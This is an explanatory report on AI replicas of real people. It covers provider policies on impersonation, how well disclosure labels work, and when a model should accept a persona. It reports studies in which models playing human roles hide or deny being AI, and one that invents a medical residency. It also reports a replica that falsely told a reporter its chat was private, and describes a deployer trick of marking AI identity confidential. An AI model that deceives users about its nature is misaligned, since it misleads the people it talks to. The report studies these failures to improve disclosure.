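xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its acceptable use policy under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person." ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a site that tracks companies' terms, shows August 14, 2026 as the date on one recent version. "Deceptively" suggests that the test is whether the audience is fooled. But the line appears in a list of ways to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, and someone who has licensed her likeness has no such complaint. If Pruitt authorizes an unlabelled replica, the word "deceptively"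 points towards a violation and the list it appears in points the other way.

Meta's policy for Llama 4, the open-weight models it released in April 2025, prohibits impersonating another person without consent, authorization or a legal right. It separately prohibits representing the model's outputs as human-generated. Pruitt's permission satisfies only the first rule. The policy is hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't read transcripts or suspend accounts.

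### How avatar companies check the person

Companies that sell synthetic voices and avatars put varying effort into checking permission, but they can check it more easily than the company supplying the language model because they have recordings of the person and can compare them with whoever is making the request.

The weakest check is a box the customer ticks to confirm they have the right to use the voice. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four of them, including ElevenLabs' quick clone, had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone from public audio. For its professional clones, ElevenLabs asked the speaker to read a short text aloud and compared the recording with the uploaded samples. HeyGen and Synthesia, which sell video avatars, have asked the person to record a consent statement on camera.

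A live statement is good evidence that the person took part, but much weaker evidence of what they agreed to. Pruitt would read out the same sentence whether she expected an intranet tool or a telephone sales campaign. A vendor could easily strengthen that evidence by having her read out the purpose and end date as well.

These checks also don't work for someone who can no longer speak clearly. Jennifer Wexton couldn't have read a test sentence in her old voice. ElevenLabs dealt directly with her office, which is slower but gives better evidence of what she wanted.

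Besides checking consent, ElevenLabs began in 2024 to block clones of candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, starting with the United States and Britain. Software that recognizes a candidate's voice can stop a hoaxer, but it will also stop the candidate unless the company makes an exception. A block limited to those elections wouldn't affect Adair, who is running for Congress.

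Some vendor terms also protect actors who license their faces as stock avatars, which any customer can use. Synthesia's terms, for example, prohibit using a stock avatar to create or sell NFTs (tradable digital tokens), according to ConductAtlas. A similar ban on presenting an avatar as a government minister might have helped Anila Bisha. Vendors often revise their terms and checks, so a deployer should read the current ones before recording anybody.

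### Two replicas under five policies

A replica built from several companies' products must follow all of their policies. If Adair's campaign combines an ElevenLabs voice with an OpenAI language model, OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots applies regardless of what ElevenLabs allows.

In the table, Pruitt's replica answers customers' questions on her company's public website, and Adair's replica answers voters' questions on her campaign website. Both women have given full permission, and both replicas generate their own answers and speak them in a cloned voice. The table covers only the rules on impersonation, disclosure and campaigning.

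| Policy | Pruitt's replica, labelled | Adair's replica, labelled | The same replicas without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed, but **no answer** on whether an invented promise is a "fabricated statement" | Both prohibited |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Probably allowed, but **no answer** on whether "impersonation" covers authorized replicas | Prohibited as a campaign chatbot | Pruitt's probably prohibited as deceit; Adair's prohibited |
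| Google, December 2024 | Allowed | Allowed if it doesn't mislead people about democratic processes | Prohibited if the aim is to deceive; **no answer** if the deployer is only careless |
| xAI (SpaceXSI), August 2026 | Allowed by the impersonation rule | Allowed by the impersonation rule | **No answer** on whether the person's consent excuses deceiving the audience |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Allowed | Allowed by the impersonation rule | Prohibited if the deployer presents the answers as human; **no answer** if it says nothing |

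If a policy doesn't make clear whether a use is allowed, the deployer can send the provider the label, the system prompt and the authorization record, and ask for a written decision. OpenAI sometimes grants individual partners exceptions to its policies, but each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. If OpenAI granted one for the replica on Adair's website, her campaign would have to ask again before letting it phone voters.

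## Writing a disclosure that people notice and understand

An employee can read a label that satisfies Anthropic and the European Commission and still think Joan Pruitt wrote the answer. To write a better label, a deployer first needs to know how much people can work out on their own.

### What people can tell without a label

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) tested whether employees of the software company Zapier could tell answers by their chief executive, Wade Foster, from answers by a chatbot trained on his Slack messages, emails and public statements. The 105 employees who took part recognized the bot's answers 59% of the time, a little better than guessing. Working at the company longer hardly helped. People with at least three years there were right 62% of the time, and newer staff 58%, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before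 Using AI to Write Messages* (2025).

Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they thought the bot had written them, even if Foster had. This could be because people assume that weak answers come from a bot. So the researchers ran a second study, in which 218 people read real and AI-generated answers from chief executives to investors' questions. Answers labelled as AI got lower ratings regardless of who had written them, which suggests that the label itself is partly responsible.

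Those results come from 2024 technology. The replica experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026 also used an older model. Only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards, when asked directly, that they had suspected an AI. Friends aren't much good at spotting human impostors either. In a separate set of 30 rounds with human impostors, players picked the right friend 17 times, and those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average. These players all knew that somebody was trying to fool them, whereas Pruitt's employees would have no reason to be on guard.

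Cloned voices are no easier to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI only about 60% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. But in one of them, people who knew a professor correctly recognized a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

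In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance on average. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can now imitate. Brief training doesn't seem to help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that it changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't make them any better at spotting it.

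A deployer who leaves off the label because "everyone can tell" is therefore probably wrong, even about colleagues who know the speaker well.

### What a label changes

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a video once they know it's fake. In the first two experiments, an invented local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, an invented vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning. A control group saw a version of the official's video in which background noise drowned out the confession.

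The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and gave the fake video (or, for the control group, the obscured one) as a reason.

| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: official | – | – | 40 of 75 | 12 of 100 |
| 2: official | 32 of 37 | 25 of 40 | 16 of 34 | 5 of 48 |
| 3: influencer | 49 of 56 | – | 28 of 50 | – |

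Participants also rated guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Some of the remaining effect came from people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it as evidence of guilt.

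The groups were small, and the story was fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as a clue in the story.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with far larger samples. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a deepfake video showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced belief in his guilt, but people who saw the warning and the video still thought him guiltier than people who saw neither. The warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, and Spearing and colleagues point out that real labels are often subtler and easier to miss.

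Their second experiment also varied whether a voiceover introduced the witness as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. This introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did (partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.103 for the introduction and 0.060 for the warning). People apparently still care who is supposed to be speaking after they learn that the speaker is fake. If the same is true of authorized replicas, Pruitt's reputation will lead people to give her replica's answers more weight even when they know it's an AI.

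*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that telling readers an AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive either. The study's 1,601 American participants read messages about policies such as drug imports and college athletes' pay. The label described the source as an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy," and a less flattering label might have reduced the messages' influence.

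*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested AI labels on a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Readers thought a news article about a proposed policy was less accurate when it had a label, though the label had few wider effects.

A labelled replica may still persuade people, and that isn't necessarily a failure. If Pruitt's avatar reads a script she approved, her staff have good reason to believe it. The label is meant to help them decide what to ask, what to reveal and how much to rely on the answer. If the replica wrongly tells an employee that the Leeds plant is safe, the company has to find that employee and correct the claim, because saying "this was an AI" will leave some of the belief in place.

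### The price of being honest

In a 2024 New York University study, AI disclosures on political ads hurt the candidates who used generative AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers of attack ads trusted the candidate under attack more than the one who had made the ad, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Participants from both parties still preferred a disclaimer on any use of AI, including harmless uses.

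The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with the same script but an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Each ran with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply as soon as the line appeared, and viewers became more suspicious even of the ad without AI. Many people missed the line in small type, while larger type reduced viewers' trust. This evidence is suggestive at best, because consultants have an interest in lighter rules and the article gives neither the sample size nor the size of the drop.

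Disclosure can have a similar effect in private messages. Liu and colleagues cite research in which readers trusted the writer of an email less once they learned that an AI had helped write it.

Deployers can lose trust by disclosing the AI, which gives them an incentive to hide it. Let *c* be the trust a deployer loses by disclosing, *L* the trust it loses if it hides the AI and people find out, and *p* the chance that they do. A deployer that cares only about its own reputation will hide the AI whenever *p* × *L* is smaller than *c*. For a single email, *p* is tiny, so even a large *L* may not deter anyone.

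An undisclosed replica is more likely to be exposed the more conversations it has. If each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, then at Lennybot's rate of about 100 conversations a day, the chance of exposure within a month is about 95%. Exposure can also reduce trust in messages the replica didn't write. Harvard Business Review warns that employees who discover one hidden use of AI may start to believe that a bot drafted every message.

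Many political campaigns don't seem to disclose their use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used AI detectors to check the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office. Detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, and the campaigns that used it often didn't disclose it. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections didn't use measurably less of it overall, though those in federal races used modestly less. Detectors make mistakes. Nearly all these laws also cover only "materially deceptive" content, so a campaign that doesn't disclose its AI use may not be breaking any rule. The study can't show why campaigns stay silent. Fear of the penalty for disclosing is a plausible reason, but some campaigns may not think a touched-up paragraph is worth mentioning.

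Part of the penalty is fair. If advice is worth less to callers because Rachitsky didn't give it himself, a deployer who hides the AI is taking credit it hasn't earned. But Zapier's staff also marked down answers that Foster had written, and the consultants' label hurt an ad with no AI in it. Clearer labels might reduce the unfair part. The wording "manipulated or generated" covers both a forged confession and a candidate's avatar reading her own script, so viewers have reason to suspect the worst. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that explain how content was made from labels that focus on potential harm. An authorized replica normally needs the first kind.

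Vague labels also make people doubt genuine recordings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder about deepfakes lowered the average guilt rating for a real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not help participants recognize the fake. Pruitt Valve should therefore label its chief executive's replica every time and leave her own recordings unlabeled, rather than put "may contain AI" under everything she publishes.

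### How people feel about hidden clones

In the clone interviews by Liu and colleagues, 18 of the 32 participants were interviewed as friends of someone a clone portrayed. These friends almost always wanted to know when they were talking to a clone. They reacted worst to an imagined clone that would turn down invitations on somebody's behalf without saying it was a clone. They were more comfortable with the chatbots they tried, which the interviewer had told them beforehand were AI. People imagining a clone of themselves were sometimes less keen on disclosing it, because doing so could damage their friends' impression of them. Most participants thought disclosure should depend on the case.

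None of the people interviewed had actually found out afterwards that they had been talking to a clone instead of a friend, so their objections to hidden clones are predictions about how they would feel. The participants were also young, and all were on friendly terms with the person portrayed. A customer who had paid for the person's attention would surely be more upset to discover a hidden clone.

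The interviews are more useful for understanding what happens when a clone gets something wrong. One friend asked a clone to name the worst film it had ever watched. It picked *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew that the real person had never seen it. People who knew the real person less well expected to rely more on the impression the clone gave, so they would be less likely to catch such a mistake. Even those who noticed one said they would often let it pass because raising it would be awkward, though they would speak up if the error was serious and the friendship close.

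Few employees will email their chief executive to say that her replica got something wrong, so a deployer shouldn't read much into an absence of complaints. The notice should include an easy way to report a mistake without confronting the person portrayed.

### When to disclose, and in what form

The notice should come before the conversation starts. In both deepfake studies, the specific warning came before the video, so the studies don't show how much less effective a later one would be. But Spearing and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people keep using false information after a clear correction. A late notice also can't help somebody who has already told the replica about a medical problem. And a deployer that discloses late, as Customers Bank did with an executive's replica, gives people a reason to wonder what else it left out.

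One notice at the start won't be enough for a long conversation, but nobody should assume that repeating it every few minutes works better. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers with 52 participants, lists habituation among the questions that future experiments need to answer. It seems more sensible to tie reminders to events:

- the employee returns after a break, or somebody new joins;
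- the conversation moves to a subject on which the person portrayed hasn't taken a position;
- the employee starts to confide something;
- the employee seems to think that the real person is present.

A reminder that addresses the mistake an employee is about to make will do more good than saying "I am an AI" a third time. If the employee begins to describe a conflict with a manager, for example, the replica can say, "Before you go on, Joan won't normally read this, but the communications office can."

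The form of a disclosure depends on the channel. A phone caller can't see a label, so the notice has to be spoken. A different voice should probably read it, because hearing Joan Pruitt's voice say that it isn't Joan Pruitt is confusing. A video needs speech for people who can't see the screen and text for people who watch with the sound off. In a written chat, the disclosure works best in the name next to each reply, because it stays visible after the opening notice has scrolled away. "Joan's AI" takes up hardly more room than "Joan." Readers are likely to miss tiny grey type at the bottom of the page, so it mostly protects the deployer from complaints.

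People will also share replies out of context. A screenshot may leave out the banner at the top of the page, and a ten-second clip may leave out the spoken notice. Metadata and watermarks are a weak backup, since Gueorguieva and colleagues note that short social media posts often lack them. A label that stays near the speaker's face throughout a video will remain in most clips unless someone deliberately crops it out.

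Copied text is harder, because only the words survive. A replica can reduce the problem by using the third person for anything that sounds like a commitment. "Joan's strategy document gives three reasons for dropping small valves" is still accurate when an employee pastes it into an email, whereas "I decided to drop them for three reasons" looks like a quotation from Pruitt. The third person makes the replica a little less lifelike, but that seems acceptable on an intranet. It also helps with audio that has been cut into short pieces. Nothing will stop a determined forger, but the general counsel's transcripts can show what the replica said.

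### Four facts a disclosure can carry

A disclosure can state four separate facts:

1. An AI is speaking.
2. The person portrayed authorized it.
3. The person did or didn't approve these particular words.
4. The person will or won't see the exchange.

Telling people that Pruitt authorized the replica helps them distinguish it from a hoax, but it can also mislead them. An employee who reads that the replica is "official", or that Pruitt approved it, may well conclude that she also approved what it says. Any notice that mentions her permission should therefore also mention whether she has approved the answers.

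Foster seems to distinguish between AI-written messages he has approved and those he hasn't. He told Harvard Business Review that he doesn't disclose AI help every time he sends a message, because everyone at Zapier knows he uses it and he stands by everything he sends. That is a reasonable policy for drafts he has read. When he considered letting employees chat with the "Wade Bot" directly, he said it would need caveats so that people didn't treat its responses as his directives. The same bot would be writing in the same style, but he would not have approved the words.

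The person's access to the exchange is the easiest fact to forget, and the replica can get it wrong. An Axios reporter asked the replica of Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, whether he had access to their chat. The replica said no, the chat was totally private. Ladjevardian then said that he could access it, and that the answer was probably a "bug." The deployer, not the model, should write this part of the notice. The notice should also name anyone else who can read the chat, since an employee may care more about their own manager reading it than about Pruitt doing so.

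### Three notices for the same replica

Take Pruitt's intranet replica. She hasn't seen its answers in advance and doesn't normally read the chats, but the communications office can. Here is a weak notice:

> Welcome to Ask Joan, the official digital twin of our chief executive.

The notice mentions Pruitt's permission and little else. A cautious reader may work out that a "digital twin" is software, but nothing in the notice indicates that Pruitt hasn't seen the answers.

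An adequate notice takes two sentences:

> This is an AI imitating Joan Pruitt, with her permission. She hasn't approved its answers.

This notice covers the first three facts and takes about six seconds to read aloud. An employee could still think that Pruitt will read the conversation later, and can't tell from the notice whether she'll stand by any of it.

A full notice covers that too:

> This is an AI imitating Joan Pruitt, with her permission. It writes its own answers, and Joan doesn't see them before you do. She endorses the general picture it gives of the 2026 strategy, but not its exact words. It can't make promises for her. Joan won't normally read this chat, but the communications office can. You can write to her office to reach Joan herself or report a mistake.

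The table compares the three notices, assuming that the employee reads and understands them.

| False belief | Weak | Adequate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human is answering | May remain | Removed | Removed |
| Pruitt herself is present | May remain | Removed | Removed |
| She chose these words | Remains, and "official" may strengthen it | Removed | Removed |
| She will learn what the employee said | Remains | Remains | Removed |
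| She will stand by every answer | Remains | Weakened | Removed, with a clear limit on what she does stand behind |

These entries are based on the wording, not on an experiment. Most labels in the studies above only identified something as AI or fake, so nobody yet knows how much the full notice would reduce trust in Pruitt or how many employees would finish reading it. The full notice is 69 words long and takes nearly half a minute to say aloud. On a phone line, the deployer could play the adequate notice plus a sentence about who can hear the call, and offer the rest on request. On the intranet, the adequate notice can stay at the top of the chat with the full one directly below it.

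Pruitt should promise to stand behind the "general picture" only if someone checks enough transcripts to know that the replica gets it right. Otherwise, the notice should omit that promise and tell employees to confirm anything important with a person.

A scripted replica needs much less disclosure. If Pruitt's avatar delivers a message she has read and approved, the notice can be "AI made this video. Joan approved the script." An employee who replies to the video still needs to know who will read the reply.

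Before launch, the company can test the notice by letting twenty employees use the replica for five minutes, then asking them who wrote the answers, whether Pruitt will see what they typed, and what they would do if an answer turned out to be wrong. If several expect her to read the chat, the notice needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

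## When the model should accept, flag or refuse the role

Pruitt Valve can test its notice on twenty employees, but the model that writes the replica's answers will probably never see the notice, because it appears on the intranet page, outside the conversation. The model has to decide whether and how to play Joan Pruitt while knowing much less than her general counsel does.

### What the model can see

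The model receives the system prompt, any passages that the retrieval software adds, and the conversation so far. For Pruitt's replica, the prompt might begin:

> You are Joan Pruitt, chief executive of Pruitt Valve. She has authorized this replica. Answer employees' questions about the 2026 strategy in her voice.

The model can't verify the second sentence. A full authorization record would at least list the subjects to avoid, but someone could forge that too. Without a rule in the prompt, some systems in Ren's experiment acted on a claim of verbal permission alone.

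The model often doesn't know who is reading, either. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model used through OpenAI's API has "no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The person asking "Joan" about valves could be an employee, or an engineer testing the chat window.

The model can still check some things itself. It can check whether the prompt limits the subjects it may discuss and whether a question falls outside those limits. It can detect an instruction to pass for human, and it may recognize that the person named in the prompt is a senator up for re-election. It can also answer truthfully when someone asks what it is.

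### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI ranks the instructions a model receives. The company's fixed rules come first, then rules it can change through messages that only it can send, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last, guidelines that even context can override. A deployer who builds a replica on OpenAI's API is the developer, so its system prompt outranks anything a user types. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when instructions are ambiguous. It also gives developers broad latitude, partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors.

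It's less clear whether OpenAI lets a developer make the model lie about being an AI. OpenAI bans even white lies, and it lets a model answer "how are you?" naturally only when that's unlikely to make the user think it's human. But a comment on one of its examples says a model should "never lie unless explicitly instructed," and its rules for agents prohibit deception unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize it.

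When people probe for confidential instructions, OpenAI ranks revealing them as worse than lying about them. A deployer could try to exploit this by marking as confidential the fact that the replica is an AI. That would stretch a rule meant for people trying to extract hidden prompts. OpenAI's fixed rules also require models to avoid breaking the law, which might stop the model from lying to a caller in the EU, if it knew the caller was there.

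OpenAI published that edition in October 2025 and has revised it since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updates in December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, unsupported premises, and models' capabilities and limits. Personas and impersonation don't appear in the listed changes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might have written. But the wording is firm on admitting to being an AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the rule that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know," even while playing "a non-Claude AI persona." The same sentence also bans deceiving people into thinking they're talking with a person, and this applies even if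 nobody asks. An operator (Anthropic's word for a company that builds on its API) that wanted an unlabelled "Joan" to pass for the real Joan would be asking Claude to break that ban.

None of these rules mentions the permission of a living person the model plays. Anthropic's sentence refers to AI personas, which fits "Joan's AI" better than "Joan." Neither company gives the person portrayed any standing. Anthropic names itself, operators and users as the parties Claude serves, and OpenAI's list is similar. If Pruitt heard about a bad answer, opened the chat and typed "This is Joan. Stop," the model couldn't confirm it was her. Under OpenAI's ranking she would be an ordinary user, so the communications office would outrank her on the use of her own name.

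OpenAI tells models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality" and not to message third parties on their own initiative. A model that doubts the permission can tell the deployer or the caller, but it shouldn't email Pruitt's office.

### How often models admit to being AI

Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) examines how to measure such gaps. The most relevant tests for replicas check whether a model playing a human will admit to being an AI.

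*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models. Each played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner and a classical musician. In two control conditions, the system prompt was either empty or described the model as an AI assistant. Diep held 50 conversations per model in each condition. In each conversation, he asked the same four questions about the model's expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Another AI model judged whether the model acknowledged being an AI in each of the 19,200 answers.

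Nearly all the answers in the control conditions disclosed that the speaker was an AI, but only 36% of those in the human roles did. Models playing a neurosurgeon disclosed it in 3.8% of first answers. In one conversation, the model recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so these rates show how often models leave the fact out, not how often they deny it. Larger models didn't reliably disclose it more often.

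In a separate experiment, Diep varied the neurosurgeon prompt. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" nearly tripled the disclosure rate, while "Always prioritize honesty" barely raised it. Describing the role as roleplay reduced the disclosure rate to 12.4%. The effect of the instruction about the model's true nature ranged from a rise of 89.5 percentage points in one model to a fall of 8 in another.

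*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models say they are AI when asked directly, using 20 phrasings of the question. Most of the six text models disclosed it almost every time as ordinary assistants, but less than half the time when the prompt gave them a human identity, such as a 20-year-old called Jane. When the prompt also told them not to say they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. The researchers then added a line at the start of the prompt that required disclosure, but the rate stayed below 25%.

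*RealityTest* (2026), also from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 written or spoken responses in five languages. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The rate at which models disclosed being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Among OpenAI's text models, GPT-4o disclosed it 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

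| Test | What the prompt told the model | Answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diep, indirect questions | Nothing, or that it was an AI assistant | 99.8–99.9% |
| | To be one of four human professionals | 36.2% |
| | To be a neurosurgeon (separate experiment) | 22.7% |
| | The same, and to prioritize honesty | 26.2% |
| | The same, and to answer honestly about its true nature | 66.6% |
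| Gausen and colleagues, direct questions, text | To be a human character | Under 50% for most models |
| | The same, and not to say it was an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |
| *RealityTest*, direct questions, best models | Nothing | 75–91% |
| | To play a role | 52–78% |
| | The same, and "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 said it was an AI close to 90% of the time without a role and less than 5% of the time when told never to say so. Anthropic had already published its rule against denying being an AI. The benchmark counts evasive answers as failures along with outright claims to be human, so the result doesn't prove that the model broke the rule. But a caller who gets an evasive answer still doesn't know whether they're talking to a person or an AI.

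All three tests used invented characters, and several of the models are now out of date. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March. A replica of a real person could be more misleading. A suspicious caller could have discovered that the neurosurgeon's residency never happened. But if Pruitt's replica mentions the year she joined the company, an employee who checks will find that it's correct. Her communications office should put a version of Diep's more specific line in the system prompt, then test the model in the role by asking the question in many ways.

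### Refuse everyone, trust the deployer, or set conditions

A model provider could train its models to refuse every request to speak as a named living person. The model can't distinguish true claims of permission from false ones, so refusing in both cases may be safest. The rule is also easy to publish and test, and it leaves deployers little to argue about. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues more broadly for clear rules, on the grounds that people need to understand how AI is treating them so that they can question it.

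But this rule works only if the model recognizes the person. A deployer could delete "Joan Pruitt" from the prompt, describe a blunt valve-company executive and let the retrieval software supply her memos. A separate speech engine would add her voice afterwards, so the language model would never process the audio. The rule would mostly turn away deployers who name the person openly. Some of them would switch to open-weight models, which often failed to mention being an AI in Diep's tests.

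The opposite policy is to take the deployer's word. The deployer has an account and has accepted the provider's terms, so the provider can suspend the account and Pruitt can sue the deployer. The model can only ask for more text, which a liar can write as easily as an honest deployer. Human workers often rely on an employer's word too. A temp who types a letter for the chief executive to sign doesn't normally demand proof that the chief executive wants it sent.

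The deployer can only vouch for Pruitt's permission, and her employees never gave theirs. Even if she did agree, the model isn't entitled to tell them that she's there. OpenAI expects competition to discipline developers, but that won't help much here, because users can't abandon a product for deceiving them if they never find out.

The model could instead accept the role on three conditions:

- The audience learns at the start that it's an AI. The model can tell them itself if the prompt doesn't mention a label.
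- The prompt states what the replica is for and which subjects it may discuss.
- The model answers sincere questions about itself truthfully, whatever the prompt says.

The model can act on each of these conditions, but it can't confirm permission. The conditions should also deter the most dangerous impostors. Someone who wants to use a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer needs the accountant to believe it's really her, so he has little use for a replica that admits to being an AI.

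The conditions protect the audience much better than they protect Pruitt. Someone could run a labelled, truthful replica of her with a carefully written scope without ever asking her permission. Truthful answers also do little for people who don't ask whether they're talking to an AI, and in *RealityTest* only 31% of responses were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?"

Accepting the role on conditions still seems the best policy for most replicas, as long as someone outside the conversation checks that the person gave permission when a false claim of permission could do serious damage.

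### A thousand requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests to play a named living person (all numbers here are invented). Every deployer claims to have permission, but 50 are lying. Each genuine replica produces 1 unit of benefit, and each false one does 10 units of harm. The conditions exclude 35 of the 50 liars, mostly because those liars need to hide the AI. They also exclude 50 of the 950 honest deployers, who don't want a label or never write a scope.

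| Policy | Lost benefit | False replicas accepted | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust the deployer | 0 | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Set conditions | 50 | 15 | 150 | 750 |

If each false replica does harm *h*, trusting the deployer yields 950 − 50*h*, setting conditions yields 900 − 15*h*, and refusing everyone yields 0. Trusting the deployer is therefore best when *h* is below about 1.4, setting conditions is best between about 1.4 and 60, and refusing everyone is best above 60.

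| Harm per false replica | Possible use | Refuse everyone | Trust the deployer | Set conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chatbot for an office party | 0 | 900 | 885 |
| 10 | A staff intranet assistant | 0 | 450 | 750 |
| 100 | A voice that can approve payments | 0 | −4,050 | −600 |

At the highest stakes, even the conditions do more harm than good, because 15 liars still get through. If a check outside the conversation stopped all but one of the liars and lost as few honest deployers as the conditions do, the net benefit would be 900 − 100 = 800. The provider could run the check and report the result to the model in a message that deployers can't write. OpenAI's ranking already has a level for messages that only the company can send.

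A deployer whose request fails the conditions is also more likely to be lying. Deployers are lying in 5% of all requests, but in 41% (35 of 85) of those that fail the conditions and less than 2% of the 915 that meet them. The model therefore has good reason to be wary of a deployer who wants to hide the AI, but it shouldn't accuse anyone of forgery, since most of the 85 deployers whose requests fail are honest.

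The share of false requests may rise above 5%, because people without permission will go wherever a bare claim of permission works. If 200 of the 1,000 requests were false and the conditions turned away the same proportions of true and false requests as before, trusting the deployer at *h* = 10 would yield −1,200, while setting conditions would yield about 158.

These totals don't show who gains and who loses. Deployers and their audiences get most of the benefit, while much of the harm falls on people portrayed without permission. A total of 750 does little for the 15 such people in the example. The example also treats all 950 genuine replicas as harmless, although some would mislead their audiences if the model accepted them without conditions, so it probably understates the value of the conditions.

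### "Are you an AI?" and "Are you really her?"

If an employee asks Pruitt's replica "Are you an AI?" and it answers "Yes," he may still think that Pruitt reads each answer before it goes out. If he asks "Are you really her?" and it answers "No, Joan isn't here," he may think somebody in the communications office is typing the replies. Both answers are true, but each could leave him with a false belief about the other question.

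| | The person herself is speaking | Someone or something else is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| **AI produces the words or voice** | Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice | Lennybot |
| **No AI** | An ordinary phone call | A hired chatter on OnlyFans |

Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity from questions about role. A model should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" in character. This works for the invented Jane because there's no real Jane whom the user might think they've reached. A model that plays a living person should treat a question like "Are you Joan Pruitt?" as one about identity, even though it looks like one about role. Joan Pruitt is real in this example, and a yes would lead the employee to believe that his chief executive is reading his messages.

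When someone sincerely asks either question, the model should therefore answer both, for example by saying "I'm an AI. Joan isn't here, and she hasn't seen this answer."

Many people ask less directly. In *RealityTest*, 18% of responses included a question about the speaker's life or background ("Are you married?"), and 11% included a request for something an AI might not be able to do, such as a video call. Participants asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. An employee who suspects that his chief executive is a bot also risks giving offense, so he might write, "Did you see my email on Tuesday?" The replica can't answer that as Pruitt without pretending to know, so it should explain what it is.

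Some questions are part of a game. If an employee asks the replica to act out Pruitt's first day at the factory and then, playing the foreman, demands to know who she is, the model can stay in character. When the model can't tell whether a question is part of the game, it should assume the question is sincere, because interrupting a game does very little harm.

### Five turns with Joan Pruitt's replica

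Martin, who works on the service team at Pruitt Valve, opens the replica on the staff intranet and first asks why the 2026 strategy moves money into repairs. The replica answers, "Joan's strategy document argues that repair contracts bring in steadier income than new valves. Would you like the figures?" The model accepts this question because Pruitt's authorization covers the subject and the channel.

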